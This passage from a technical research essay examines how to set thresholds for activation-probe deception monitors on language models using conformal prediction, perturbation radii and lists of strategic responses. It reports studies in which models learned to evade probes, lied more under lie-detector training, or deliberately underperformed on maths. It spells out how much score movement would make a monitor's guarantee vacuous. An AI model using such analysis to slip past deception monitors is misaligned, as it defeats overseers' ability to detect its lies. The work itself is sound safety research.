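| Verifier on each new case | 4.5 | 23 | 72 |
| Verifier on the calibration cases | 5.0 | 24 | 78 |

The attacks reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction only slightly, to between 87.8% and 89.0%. On CIFAR-10, the verifier more than doubled the size of the prediction sets to protect against a loss of about two percentage points. It may have protected against stronger, untested attacks, but its bounds are also looser than the true worst case. Its coverage under attack on CIFAR-10 was at least 98.6%, well above the target.

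Another reason smoothing did poorly is that Jeary and colleagues used networks with no special training against noise or attacks. The 2.3 labels that Yan and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10 came from a network trained on noisy images, at a radius about four times as large. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski also used noise-trained networks, and their sets were half the size of the verifier's at the same small radius. It is therefore hard to say how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from the network.

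Verifiers have the advantage of handling other measures of distance, such as the largest change in any single coordinate, and Jeary and colleagues also used them for predictions of numerical quantities. Their main weakness is that they scale poorly. The tighter of the two verifiers took about half a second per image on the CIFAR-10 network and seven seconds on the larger CIFAR-100 network. For very large networks, exact verification is infeasible and approximate bounds become too loose to be useful. However, if the radius applies to the activations, the verifier has to analyze only the probe, which is much easier to verify than the language model it reads.

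Another approach is to build a network whose output can't change faster than a known rate, called its Lipschitz constant. A linear probe is the simplest example, with a constant of ‖w‖. Massena and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to conformal prediction with image classifiers. In their paper on the one-sample method, Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the Massena method as needing one run per input, like verification, but covering radii about ten times smaller than smoothing does. At those radii, the one-sample method gave smaller sets, although it used a large modern image classifier. The Lipschitz approach is appealing for an activation probe because the operator designs the probe and can build the limit in.

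An operator could also attack the calibration cases and set the threshold from the resulting scores. This needs no special network and avoids loose worst-case limits. However, the guarantee covers only cases altered in the same way, and a better attack can push scores lower than the calibration attack did. In the one-sample experiments, an attack designed for smoothed scores damaged them more than a standard attack did. Attacked examples may be more useful for training the probe. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that such training works particularly well for simple models, and most probes are simple.

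Ghosh and colleagues (2023) relax the guarantee by averaging over the possible movements within the radius instead of covering the worst one. This gives smaller sets and suits errors with no preferred direction, such as sensor noise. It would be a poor match for a model whose training rewards low scores, because the model's activations would tend to move in directions that lower the score.

### Cheaper certificates that can be wrong

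A robustness certificate is a test that a prediction passes only if no movement within the radius could change it. Certificates from randomized smoothing often require about 2,000 runs per input. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, proposed replacing the certificate with a test that takes less compute but is sometimes wrong, and using conformal methods to control how often it errs. Their method certifies a single label and doesn't produce a prediction set.

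The cheap test adds noise to the input once and approves the prediction if the classifier's confidence exceeds a cut-off λ. To choose λ, Zargarbashi and colleagues run the full certificate on a few hundred calibration inputs. Only inputs that the full certificate rejects can lead to a false approval, meaning that the test approves a prediction that the adversary has changed. They pick the lowest λ at which the cheap test approves such inputs no more than a fraction

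Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ)

of the time, after the usual correction for the size of the calibration set. The normal limit then ensures that the false-approval rate is at most α for any movement within the radius. As with the one-sample method, the noise must be fresh for every input, and the adversary must not know it in advance.

On ImageNet with α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the full certificate approved 70% of predictions. The quick test approved 56%, with a false-approval rate of 2.3%. The full certificate took 2,000 runs and the quick test took 51, including the 50 runs each used to find the label to certify. Calling the full certificate whenever the quick test rejected an input raised the share of approvals to 72%, but took 829 runs on average.

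The low-compute test saves computation but approves far fewer predictions than the full certificate at larger radii. At r = 0.5, the full certificate approved 55% of predictions and the low-compute test 29%. No result is reported for the standard low-compute test at r = 0.75, which is consistent with its calibration requirement, since it would need about 1,200 examples and the experiments used between 200 and 500. A version that draws up to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration input worked at this radius with another classifier, approving 39% of predictions compared with 60% for the full certificate.

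In one experiment, a language model sorted news articles into four topics, and the adversary could insert up to r tokens. The full certificate held for 89% of predictions with one insertion and 15% with five. For the lower-compute test, the figures were 71% and 4.5%. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly even when the adversary can add only a few tokens, and a model that writes its own text can change far more.

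The calibration inputs don't need labels, an apparent advantage when deceptive examples are scarce. But the certificate covers only whether a prediction could change, not whether it is correct, so a lie that the probe confidently classifies as honest can receive approval without counting as an error. The limit on false approvals is also an average over all inputs, and Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the rate can be higher within rare classes. If 1% of cases are deceptive, the model could disguise all of them and get approval each time without exceeding a 5% limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for uses that can tolerate a known error rate, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run a more resource-intensive check.

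## Whether a perturbation radius can describe what a model does to itself

The argument for using robust coverage on activations has three premises:

1. Each deceptive case in use has a clean activation h, the vector that the probe would have read if the model had done nothing to change it. These clean cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases.
2. The model moves h by at most r.
3. The operator knows r, or a number at least as large.

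If all three conditions hold, the miss rate stays at or below α. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) defines robust coverage in terms of a clean input and a limit on how far it can move. This description fits attacks on photographs well, but it fits a model that computes its own activations much less well. A photograph exists before anyone tampers with it, an attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to keep the changes small, and in an experiment the researcher sets the radius.

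### Looking for the clean activation

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, raised this problem for attacks in general. They found more than fifty papers on defenses in which the attacker receives a randomly drawn example and may change it only slightly, but no convincing real case in which the change had to be imperceptible. Spammers compose an image from scratch to carry an advertisement past a filter, and malware authors write whatever program delivers their code. Neither starts with a random item from the filter's data, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

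A lying model is more like the spammer. It has to produce text that conveys a falsehood, and its weights, the context and that text together produce one activation vector. The model doesn't first compute an unaltered vector and then edit it.

An operator could still define a clean activation by changing one of the things that determine h. After a round of training, for example, the operator could run the new model's lies through the old weights, treat the resulting activations as the clean ones, and measure how far each is from the new model's activation for the same lie. But if training also changed which lies the model tells, or how it words them, the clean activations come from a different distribution than the calibration cases and are no longer exchangeable with them.

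When a model responds to an instruction, the clean activation could be its activation on the same text without that instruction. Kowalski and colleagues made this comparison in their copying experiments, where they knew which instruction to remove. In real use, the relevant part of the context could be anywhere in a long conversation, and removing it might also change whether the text is a lie. If the model lies in different situations from those in the calibration set, its activations have no obvious clean counterpart.

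Robust coverage holds whenever lies from the calibration source can, in principle, be paired with lies in use so that the activations in each pair are at most r apart, even if the lies in use are not perturbed versions of particular originals. The lie from the calibration source then replaces h in the proof. For a linear probe with weight vector w, it is enough to pair the scores in order, lowest with lowest. If no score in use is more than r‖w‖ below its partner, lowering the threshold by r‖w‖ preserves the bound. If a share ρ of the pairs exceeds this limit, the miss rate is at most α + ρ.

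This solves the logical problem but makes the premise harder to check, because it now compares all the lies a model will tell in use with all those it might have told at calibration. An operator has no more direct evidence for this premise than for a small total variation distance.

### No useful limit from the architecture

Language models rely on self-attention, the operation that lets each token's vector take in information from other tokens. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that the standard form of this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant. Its sensitivity at one token can grow with the variance of the other tokens' vectors, and that variance has no upper limit. This is an obstacle to deriving r from a language model's Lipschitz constant. The operator might be able to do so if the constant were small, because the model's activations could then change only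 slowly with its input.

Researchers can bound a network's sensitivity to input changes within a restricted region of inputs, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that these bounds grow with the length of the text and the size of the input vectors. Researchers can also enforce a bound during training. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes a small model with a Lipschitz constant below 2 that reached 60% accuracy at predicting Shakespeare's text. To match an ordinary small language model on a harder text-prediction task, the researchers had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. The network's true sensitivity may be far lower, but a bound that large is useless for choosing r.

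Even a small Lipschitz constant would cover only some of the ways a model can change its activations. It applies to one set of weights, and training changes the weights. It also needs a limit on how far the input moves, and a model that rewords a lie replaces whole tokens.

If every activation vector has the same length R, no two can be more than 2R apart, so a radius of 2R allows any change. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for two different prompts differed by an average angle of 34.6° at the last token of the user's message. Two vectors of length R at an angle θ are 2R·sin(θ/2) apart, which here is about 0.59R. Even a radius of 0.6R would therefore let the model replace a typical prompt's activation with that of an unrelated prompt.

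Randomized smoothing doesn't limit r either. The operator can hide the noise from the model, as Zargarbashi and colleagues require, but this protects only the part of the proof that averages over noise.

### The exact price for a linear probe

With a linear probe, lowering the threshold by r‖w‖ is the smallest adjustment that protects every case that reached the old threshold. Moving an activation by r directly against w lowers its score by exactly r‖w‖, so a smaller adjustment would miss a case that started exactly at the old threshold.

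Smoothing gives the same answer with more work, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves for classifiers with two classes. Gaussian noise spreads a linear probe's score evenly around its original value. More than half of the noisy copies therefore score above the threshold exactly when the original does, and a majority vote over the copies never changes the verdict. The radius that smoothing certifies is

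|score − threshold| / ‖w‖

for any amount of noise, which is simply the distance from the activation to the threshold.

The table below shows what the operator gives up to protect against drops in score of different sizes in the running example, where the gap between the means is 4. The last column shows the result if every deceptive score drops by that amount and the operator keeps the original threshold, set for a 5% miss rate.

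| Largest fall covered, r‖w‖ | False alarms, 5% limit on misses | False alarms, 1% limit on misses | Miss rate without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 4.7% | 5% |
| 1 | 9% | 25% | 26% |
| 2 | 36% | 63% | 64% |
| 3 | 74% | 91% | 91% |
| 4 | 95% | 99% | 99% |

When r‖w‖ reaches 4, the model can give its lies the same distribution of scores as its honest statements. The guarantee still holds, but only because the monitor flags 95% of all statements, whether honest or not. For a deception monitor, the most important change to cover is one that makes a lie look honest to the probe, but a radius large enough to cover it makes the guarantee vacuous.

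A more complex classifier can't remove this limit if the activations themselves can overlap. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) starts from the observation that if an adversary can make two examples from opposite classes indistinguishable, any classifier gets at most one of them right. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) works out the case of two normal distributions with equal variance when both classes can move. If honest and deceptive cases are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in the running example is 2.3% with no movement and 16% when each score can move by 1. When each score can move by 2, half the gap, no classifier does better than always giving the same answer.

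An operator who doesn't know r can still find out how much movement the existing threshold tolerates. Massena and colleagues derive limits on ordinary coverage under attack that hold for every radius at once, with a chosen level of confidence. For a linear probe, the operator counts the deceptive test cases that score below the threshold plus r‖w‖ and allows for sampling error. Repeating this for different values of r gives a curve like the last column of the table. The test cases must be separate from the calibration set. Massena and colleagues found a mistake in an earlier bound by Gendler and colleagues that reused the calibration scores. The curve shows how a given radius would affect the miss rate, but the operator still has to decide which radius is realistic.

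### Distance leaves out direction

Two movements of the same length can have very different effects on a probe. *A framework for auditing grounding claims* (2025) includes a worked example with a linear readout of a 64-dimensional hidden state. At a radius of 0.5, a movement shifts the output by 0.840 in the worst direction and by 0.095 on average in random directions. The difference grows with the number of dimensions. For a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096-dimensional activations, a random movement typically changes the score by 1/64 as much as the worst movement of the same length.

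Experiments on language models also show that direction matters. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B multiple-choice questions in original and reworded forms, and tried to predict which rewordings would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Their predictor used the model's original margin of preference for the correct answer, how far the activations moved, and how much that distance grew between two layers. It achieved AUROCs of 0.953 and 0.910, so distance does carry some information.

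Hu and colleagues then changed the output of one component in Qwen on questions where rewording had caused an error. Moving the output toward its value on the original question corrected 13 of 27 errors. Matched changes in random directions corrected none in 108 attempts. Hu and colleagues also prove that two changes of equal length can move a linear readout in opposite directions.

There is no agreed way to rank changes by size. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares several kinds of disturbance to language models and finds that their ranking depends on the measure used and only partly agrees between models. A developer who reports a radius therefore needs to specify the layer, the token and the measure of distance. For a linear probe, it would be more useful to report r‖w‖, the largest change in score the radius allows, in standard deviations of the score.

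### Harmless changes as a yardstick

Any practical radius should at least cover unintended changes that preserve the text's meaning. Two 2026 studies measured such changes. Khatri examined rounding differences between runs of the same model, and David and colleagues examined ordinary typing errors.

Khatri found that changing the batch size, the number of prompts processed together, shifted activations stored in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, by about 1% of their length. In float16, which keeps more digits, the shifts were about one-eighth as large. The shifts had no consistent direction. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size changed none of the probe verdicts in 201,960 comparisons.

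Typing errors have much larger effects. David and colleagues replaced a letter with its neighbor on the keyboard and measured the change in activations in three models with roughly 8 billion parameters or fewer. At the mistyped token, the activation turned by an average of 43° to 56° while its length stayed about the same. The effect fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. This table converts their angles into distances and adds Khatri's figure for comparison. Except in the last row, the measurements come from the end of the prompt.

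| Change | Angle | Distance as a share of the vector's length |
|---|---|---|
| Different batch size in bfloat16 | under 1° | 0.01 |
| Missing space ten tokens earlier | 3.4° | 0.06 |
| Wrong letter ten tokens earlier | 4.7° | 0.08 |
| Final question mark replaced by a period | 7.9° | 0.14 |
| Final question mark replaced by a slash | 26.4° | 0.46 |
| A different prompt | 34.6° | 0.59 |
| Wrong letter, measured at the mistyped token | 43° to 56° | 0.73 to 0.94 |

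A typo at the end of a question can therefore move the activation three-quarters as far as replacing the whole prompt. A radius large enough to include that shift would also include many shifts caused by changes in meaning.

A rough calculation shows how much this can weaken a certificate. If the differences between prompts are spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, an average distance of 0.59R between two prompts implies a standard deviation of about 0.0066R in each direction. If the probe's scores have that spread, the gap of 4 standard deviations in the running example is only 0.026R. A radius of 0.01R, enough to cover bfloat16 rounding, lets the score fall by 1.5 standard deviations in the worst direction, and protecting against that would raise the false alarm rate from 0.9% to 20%. A radius of 0.08R, enough to cover one wrong letter ten tokens back, lets the score fall by more than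 12 standard deviations, which would make the guarantee vacuous.

Rounding has a tiny effect on the score. Under the same assumptions, moving 0.01R in a random direction changes the score by about 0.02 standard deviations, which fits Khatri's finding that rounding almost never changes a verdict on the same prompt. The certificate is so conservative because it covers the worst direction, while rounding doesn't favor any direction.

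Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so these figures could be wrong by a large factor. If the variance along the probe's direction were a hundred times the average across directions, a radius of 0.08R would allow the score to fall by only about 1.2 standard deviations. False alarms would then rise to 13%, and the guarantee would still be useful. An operator can check how far a particular probe's score could fall by comparing r‖w‖ with the spread of its scores.

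Typing errors also affect a probe's verdicts. David and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts, using 168,440 examples from 29 datasets. They then made an average of 3.3 small edits to each test message, mostly near the end. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts before the edits and 85.4% after. If the scores were normally distributed, lowering every malicious prompt's score by 0.9 standard deviations would have the same effect.

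The actual score changes were far from uniform. On the probe's scale from 0 to 1, the median malicious prompt's score hardly changed, but one in twenty fell by at least 0.49. By the pairing argument above, lowering the threshold by 0.49 would compensate for the drop in all but about 5% of cases, so a probe that missed at most 5% of malicious prompts before the edits would miss at most about 10% after them. But lowering the threshold that far would probably cause many false alarms.

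### Where a certificate can help

The best argument for certificates is that they cover changes that are small, accidental or hard for the model to make. An operator may not be able to stop a model from making its lies look honest, but can still rule out failures that require much less. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026), for example, applies certificates to random changes in a prompt that keep its meaning. These changes can shift a model's internal outputs in a consistent direction on average, and correcting for that shift let the researchers certify a larger share of examples.

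For a deception probe, a small allowance would also cover the effects that Baldelli and colleagues measured when models tried to change their activations on a fixed sentence. These effects were about 0.04 standard deviations, and lowering the threshold by that much in the running example raises false alarms only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Choosing different sentences had a larger effect, about 1.1 standard deviations, and covering it would raise false alarms to 10%. Training might produce larger shifts than either of these.

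For accidental changes, however, operators often have better options than a perturbation radius. If the calibration examples contain typing errors as often as real messages do, exchangeability already accounts for the errors and no radius is needed. David and colleagues cite an estimate that over 40% of real inputs to language models contain typing or grammatical errors, so a calibration set of carefully edited prompts would be unrepresentative.

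An operator can also make the probe less sensitive to typing errors. Training on mistyped messages raised the share of malicious prompts caught in such messages from 85.4% to 93.8%. David and colleagues reached 98.7% by adding about 30 tokens of fixed text after the user's message, reading the activation at the end of that text, and discarding the text before the model answered. A certificate is still useful for small changes that the operator can't reproduce at calibration, such as those caused by hardware that isn't yet in use.

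A more ambitious argument is that large movements would harm the model itself. Gilmer and colleagues accept that an imperfect malware detector can be useful if it relies on features that are hard for an attacker to change. Likewise, a model may need the difference between truth and falsehood to keep a story consistent, so moving its activations a long way could damage its own work. If experiments showed that every movement beyond r made the model much less capable, r would mark a real trade-off. The operator would still have to show that the model can't hide from the probe with a shorter movement.

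A model might have to move its activations further to evade a nonlinear probe, because moving them along one direction doesn't always work. The typing study gives this little support. The catch rate fell by 12.5 percentage points for a small neural network that read a single token, and by 12.0 for a linear probe that read the same token. Probes that combined all the tokens in the message did much better, losing at most 0.5 points to errors near the end.

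That advantage shrank when David and colleagues put an error in every second word. A neural network that averaged over all tokens lost 16.8 points, while the linear probe lost 6.9. Probes that gave more weight to certain tokens lost about 3.8 points, and probes that selected the highest-scoring tokens lost about 3.9. A model that shapes its activations throughout a reply is closer to this test than to the first.

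Reading several layers could also help if they provide separate evidence. Suppose the scores at four layers vary independently and each has a gap of 4. Adding the scores and rescaling the sum to a standard deviation of 1 gives a gap of 8. A fall of 1 at every layer then lowers the combined score by 2. A threshold that allows for this fall and keeps the miss rate at 5% flags fewer than one in 100,000 honest cases, compared with about 9% for a single layer. The model would have to lower the score by 4 at all four layers to make the guarantee vacuous.

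If the four layers carry copies of the same evidence, combining them doesn't help, because the gap stays at 4 and a fall of 1 at every layer still lowers the combined score by 1. Real layers are probably in between. Each layer builds on the previous layer's output, so a single early change can affect all the later readings.

Evidence from models trained to evade probes is mixed. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) reports that models learned to evade probes that averaged over tokens but not those that used attention or the highest token score. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) found that models can learn to evade probes not used in training, including nonlinear ones, while keeping their performance on standard benchmarks. The second result weakens the argument that evasion harms performance, and makes it less likely that a richer probe will keep a trained model within a small radius.

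## Calibrating against a list of anticipated responses

A radius limits how far an activation can move but doesn't account for how the model would move it. An operator can instead list the ways the model might respond to the probe, and set the threshold so that the monitor catches most lies under every response on the list. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) shows that this takes only a small change to the ordinary method. The guarantee is as strong as the ordinary one for responses on the list, but it can fail badly for any other.

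### Strategic responses

A strategic response is a change made to an input because of the rule that will judge it, as when spammers reword an advertisement to get past a filter. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models this as a game in which a jury publishes a classifier and a contestant then makes whatever change brings the highest payoff after subtracting its cost. The jury looks for the classifier that does best once contestants have responded. Even approximating that classifier is NP-hard for arbitrary cost functions, so no efficient method is known, but the jury can come close efficiently for a natural class of cost functions.

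The definition also covers the changes in a monitored model whose training rewards low probe scores, with or without intent.

Mahrous and Di Pietro work out the best response to a linear rule. Applied to a probe, their calculation supposes that the model gains one unit for each unit by which its score w·h falls, and pays c‖h′ − h‖² for moving its activation from h to h′. The best choice is

h′ = h − w/(2c)

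Every score then falls by the same amount, ‖w‖²/(2c), as in the uniform falls of the running example. The fall is larger when the activations are easier to move. To use the formula, an operator would have to know c, which measures how hard it is for a language model to move its activations.

### Scoring each case at its worst

Let D be the list of responses. Each response Δ in D is a function that turns an activation h into another activation Δ(h), possibly with some randomness. The list should normally include the response of doing nothing. For a bound on misses, the method has three steps:

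1. Apply every response in D to each of the n deceptive calibration cases, and run the probe on the results.
2. Record only the lowest score for each case.
3. Sort these worst scores and set the threshold at the k-th smallest, with k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ as before.

By the theorem, if a new deceptive case is exchangeable with the calibration cases before any response, then with probability at least 1 − α the monitor flags it under every response in D. The proof uses the same rank argument as before. The worst score is the same function of every case, so the n + 1 worst scores are exchangeable, and the new one falls below the threshold with probability at most α. If the worst score reaches the threshold, the scores under all the other responses do too.

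The guarantee covers all the listed responses at once, so it holds even if the model sees the threshold and then picks a different response for each lie. The method needs no more deceptive examples than ordinary calibration, because it reuses each example for every response.

Csillag and colleagues prove that, if the cases are independent, the miss rate for a given calibration set is at most α + √(ln(1/δ)/2n) with confidence 1 − δ. With 999 examples, a 5% target and 95% confidence, this limit is 8.9%. The Beta distribution that describes ordinary thresholds also applies to worst scores and gives a tighter limit of 6.2%.

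### What a list can do that a radius cannot

In the running example, with a gap of 4 between the means, suppose the listed responses lower the score by 0, 1 and 2. The worst response always lowers it by 2, so the threshold drops from 2.355 to 0.355 and the false alarm rate rises from 0.9% to 36%. A radius r with r‖w‖ = 2 gives the same result.

A list does better than a radius when the model can lower the scores of only some lies. Suppose it can lower the scores of one kind of lie by 2, and this kind makes up 10% of all its lies. A radius has to allow for a drop of 2 in the score of every lie. A list can include a response that lowers only that kind's scores, which gives a threshold of about 1.73 and a false alarm rate of 4%. However, the 5% bound on missed lies is an average over all lies, and the monitor would miss 39% of the kind whose scores the model can lower.

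A simpler method calculates a separate threshold for each response and uses the most cautious one. *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging* (2024) does this for a set of known attacks on image classifiers. The method protects against a model that uses one response throughout, but not against one that chooses a response case by case. Suppose one response lowers the scores of half of the lies by 2 and another does the same to the other half. Each response alone gives a threshold of 0.72 and 24% false alarms. If the model uses whichever response works on each lie, every lie's score falls by 2 and the miss rate is 10%, twice the target. Setting the threshold from each lie's lowest score across the responses prevents this, but raises false alarms to 36%.

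### Where the list comes from

Csillag and colleagues suggest three ways to build D. The most traditional subtracts a cost from a utility:

Δ(h) = the h′ that maximizes u(h′) − c(h, h′)/λ

The function u measures how much the responder gains from being at h′, and c is the cost of getting there. For a model evading a probe, u could be the negative of the probe's score. Setting λ = 1 gives the fully rational response. As λ approaches 0, the cost of any change outweighs the gain. Csillag and colleagues recommend including a range of λ values, because real responders may make less than full effort.

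An operator could also use a simulator that proposes one change at a time, and add the results after 0, 1, 2 and more steps to the list. Csillag and colleagues mention that language models could simulate human behavior. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) compares the behavior of simulated people who follow advice from commercial language models with the best responses that theory predicts.

The remaining option is random search. At each step, the simulated responder tries a few small random changes and keeps the one with the highest utility. This doesn't require a formula for the best response, so it works with classifiers that are hard to optimize against. The number of steps represents the responder's effort.

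### Experiments on tables of data

Csillag and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets, including ones for spam filtering, credit scoring and identifying students at risk of dropping out. None involved language models or activations. They used XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, in two versions. One was trained normally, and the other was retrained ten times, each time on simulated responses to the previous version.

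The target was 90% coverage, and a case counted as covered only if its true label stayed in the prediction set under every response on the list. These results are for responses built from utility minus cost. The last column gives the increase in the average number of labels in the set.

| Dataset | Classifier | Ordinary coverage | Strategic coverage | Increase in set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Ordinary | 15% | 91% | 1.06 |
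| Spam | Retrained | 40% | 90% | 0.38 |
| Student dropout | Ordinary | 57% | 90% | 1.08 |
| Student dropout | Retrained | 76% | 91% | 0.52 |
| Income above $50,000 | Ordinary | 37% | 89% | 1.65 |
| Income above $50,000 | Retrained | 60% | 90% | 0.99 |

Across all the datasets and both kinds of response tested, ordinary conformal prediction covered between 6% and 78% of cases, and the strategic version covered between 87% and 92%. This agrees with the theorem, since the test responses came from the same list as the calibration responses. However, the strategic version produced much larger prediction sets for some datasets. The income problem has only two labels, so an increase of 1.65 in set size means that most sets contained both. Retraining the classifier reduced the increase in most cases but did not restore coverage by itself.

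The 15% figure for spam is lower than the stated response can explain. About three in five emails in this dataset are legitimate, and making them look less like spam should keep the correct label in their prediction sets. The simulated changes seem to have made some legitimate emails look like spam, so the spam results may overstate both the damage and the drawbacks of repairing it.

### When the model does something else

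Suppose the operator in the running example lists falls of 0, 1 and 2, and the model's deceptive scores fall by some other amount.

| Actual fall | Miss rate with the list | Miss rate with the ordinary threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 26% |
| 2 | 5% | 64% |
| 3 | 26% | 91% |
| 4 | 64% | 99% |

The list still helps at a fall of 3, but the miss rate is five times the target. Csillag and colleagues found the same pattern with random search. Coverage held when the simulated people made less effort than the calibration had allowed for, but generally failed when they made more, unless the calibration had allowed for so many steps that further effort changed little.

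Hu and Su's experiment on peer pressure shows how easily a plausible list can miss the response that matters. They showed language models six kinds of invented discussion among peers. Coverage fell only in the two where every peer gave the same wrong answer, and rose in the four where the peers disagreed or were all correct. An operator who had anticipated only those four would have had little protection against the other two.

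Csillag and colleagues also prove a bound for a response Δ* that is missing from the list. In terms of misses, it is

miss rate ≤ α + the smallest value, over Δ in D, of the average distance between Δ(h) and Δ*(h)

The distance is total variation, calculated for each case and then averaged. A deterministic response puts all its probability on a single activation, so two deterministic responses that differ on a case are at distance 1 on that case, however small the difference. If the actual fall is 3 and the listed fall is 2, the bound on the miss rate is 105%, which is vacuous.

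The total variation bound on whole distributions gives a better answer here. The listed and actual score distributions have means one standard deviation apart, which gives a total variation distance of 0.38, so the miss rate is at most 43%. The distributions overlap because lies vary naturally, and a case-by-case comparison ignores this variation.

Randomness in the responses makes the case-by-case bound useful, which is why Csillag and colleagues recommend it. Suppose the list contains one response, which lowers each score by a random amount with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. If the scores actually fall by a random amount with mean 3 and the same standard deviation, the distance between the two responses is 0.38 in every case. The bound on the miss rate is again 43%, and the actual miss rate is 17%. But the extra spread lowers the threshold to −0.33, so the monitor now flags 63% of honest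 cases instead of 36%.

Randomizing the list is not enough if the model's own response is deterministic, because a fall of exactly 3 is at distance 1 from any smooth spread of falls. The operator could make every response random by adding noise to the activations, but this is randomized smoothing again, and the resulting bound depends on how far the model moves the activations.

Csillag and colleagues also added noise to the responses the classifiers received in use, without changing the list. Coverage stayed roughly intact with a little noise but failed with a lot. The retrained classifier, which had produced smaller prediction sets when the list was accurate, was more sensitive to errors in the list than the other classifier.

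### A model may start or stop lying

Strategic conformal prediction assumes that a response changes the features but not the true label. Csillag and colleagues call this assumption restrictive but typical of the field, and leave responses that also change the label to future work. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes gaming, which changes only the prediction, from improvement, which changes the outcome. For example, a student who buys a better-written application is gaming, while one who studies harder may improve.

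When a monitored model improves by becoming more honest, the monitor may miss a larger share of the lies that remain. Suppose the model used to lie in 1,000 situations and the limit on misses is 5%. If the list is right, the monitor fails to flag at most 50 of those lies on average. If the model now tells the truth in 800 of those situations, up to 50 of the remaining 200 lies could still go unflagged, a miss rate of 25%. The operator misses no more lies than before, but the 5% limit no longer holds for the remaining lies, which may be the ones the probe is worst at detecting.

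A model that starts to lie in situations where it used to be honest is more dangerous. The calibration covers only situations in which the model originally lied, so the guarantee doesn't cover the new lies, even if the list of anticipated responses is complete.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports both honesty and evasion after training with a lie detector. One model lied in 8% of its responses when the detector caught 95% of lies, and another lied in 93% when the detector caught 57%.

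Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, allow labels to change when people respond to the classifier. They assume that the relation between features and outcomes stays fixed, so a person whose features change has the same chance of a good outcome as people who already had those features. With a single feature, the best threshold then lies between the one that ignores responses and the stricter one that treats them all as gaming. Applied to a probe, their assumption would mean that a lie whose activations come to resemble those of honest statements has probably become honest. But this rules out the evasion that the monitor has to guard against.

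### Responses that depend on the threshold

Csillag and colleagues let the listed responses depend on the probe's score function but not on the threshold. Otherwise the calculation would be circular, because the threshold comes from the list.

The guarantee can still hold when the response depends on the threshold. In the model of Shrivastava and colleagues, people gain only if the decision changes, so those within reach of the threshold move exactly to it and everyone else stays where they are. A deceptive model that behaved this way would lower a score just enough to get under the threshold, so its response would change whenever the threshold did. But if no score can fall by more than 2, a list that includes a fall of 2 covers all these responses. In general, the guarantee holds for any response that never takes a case below the lowest score it would get under the listed responses.

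The problem is harder when the threshold changes what the model is able or inclined to do. Cundy and Gleave moved the detector's threshold to vary the share of lies caught, and the model's behavior after training depended heavily on the threshold. Csillag and colleagues propose listing the response to every possible threshold. For responses learned in training, each entry would need its own training run, and an operator could complete only a few.

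Suppose the operator trains one test model against the ordinary threshold of 2.355, adds its response to the list, and gets a new threshold of 0.355. A model trained against 0.355 may respond in a way that isn't on the list. The operator could repeat the process and hope it reaches an equilibrium, where the threshold and the response no longer change.

### Test models as a source of responses

Researchers often train language models, called model organisms, to misbehave in known ways so they can test detection methods on them. A collection of model organisms could supply the list with responses that no formula would predict.

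The method above needs the same case under every response, but separately trained test models each tell different lies. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes an alternative that guarantees coverage for each of several data sources and for any mixture of them. It keeps a label if the largest of the sources' p-values is high enough. For a probe with a threshold, this amounts to computing a separate threshold from each test model's lies and using the lowest, so each model needs its own 99 lies for a 1% bound.

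Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 test models. One kind assumes that the user is a woman when this affects a translation, but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English. Their two activation probes had median AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.87 on models that were only told to lie, but both fell to 0.75 on the trained models. In the running example, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of just under 1. At that gap, limiting misses to 5% means flagging about three-quarters of honest cases. Adding such models to the list could therefore make the guarantee nearly vacuous, even though none of them was trained to evade a detector.

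It is also hard to establish that a test model is lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of test models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that fine-tuning may also teach a model only a simple reflex rather than a deceptive strategy.

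Such labelling errors can greatly increase false alarms. Suppose a tenth of the statements labelled as lies in the calibration set are sincere and score like honest ones. In the running example, the threshold for a 5% miss rate then falls from 2.355 to about 0, and the false alarm rate rises from 0.9% to 50%.

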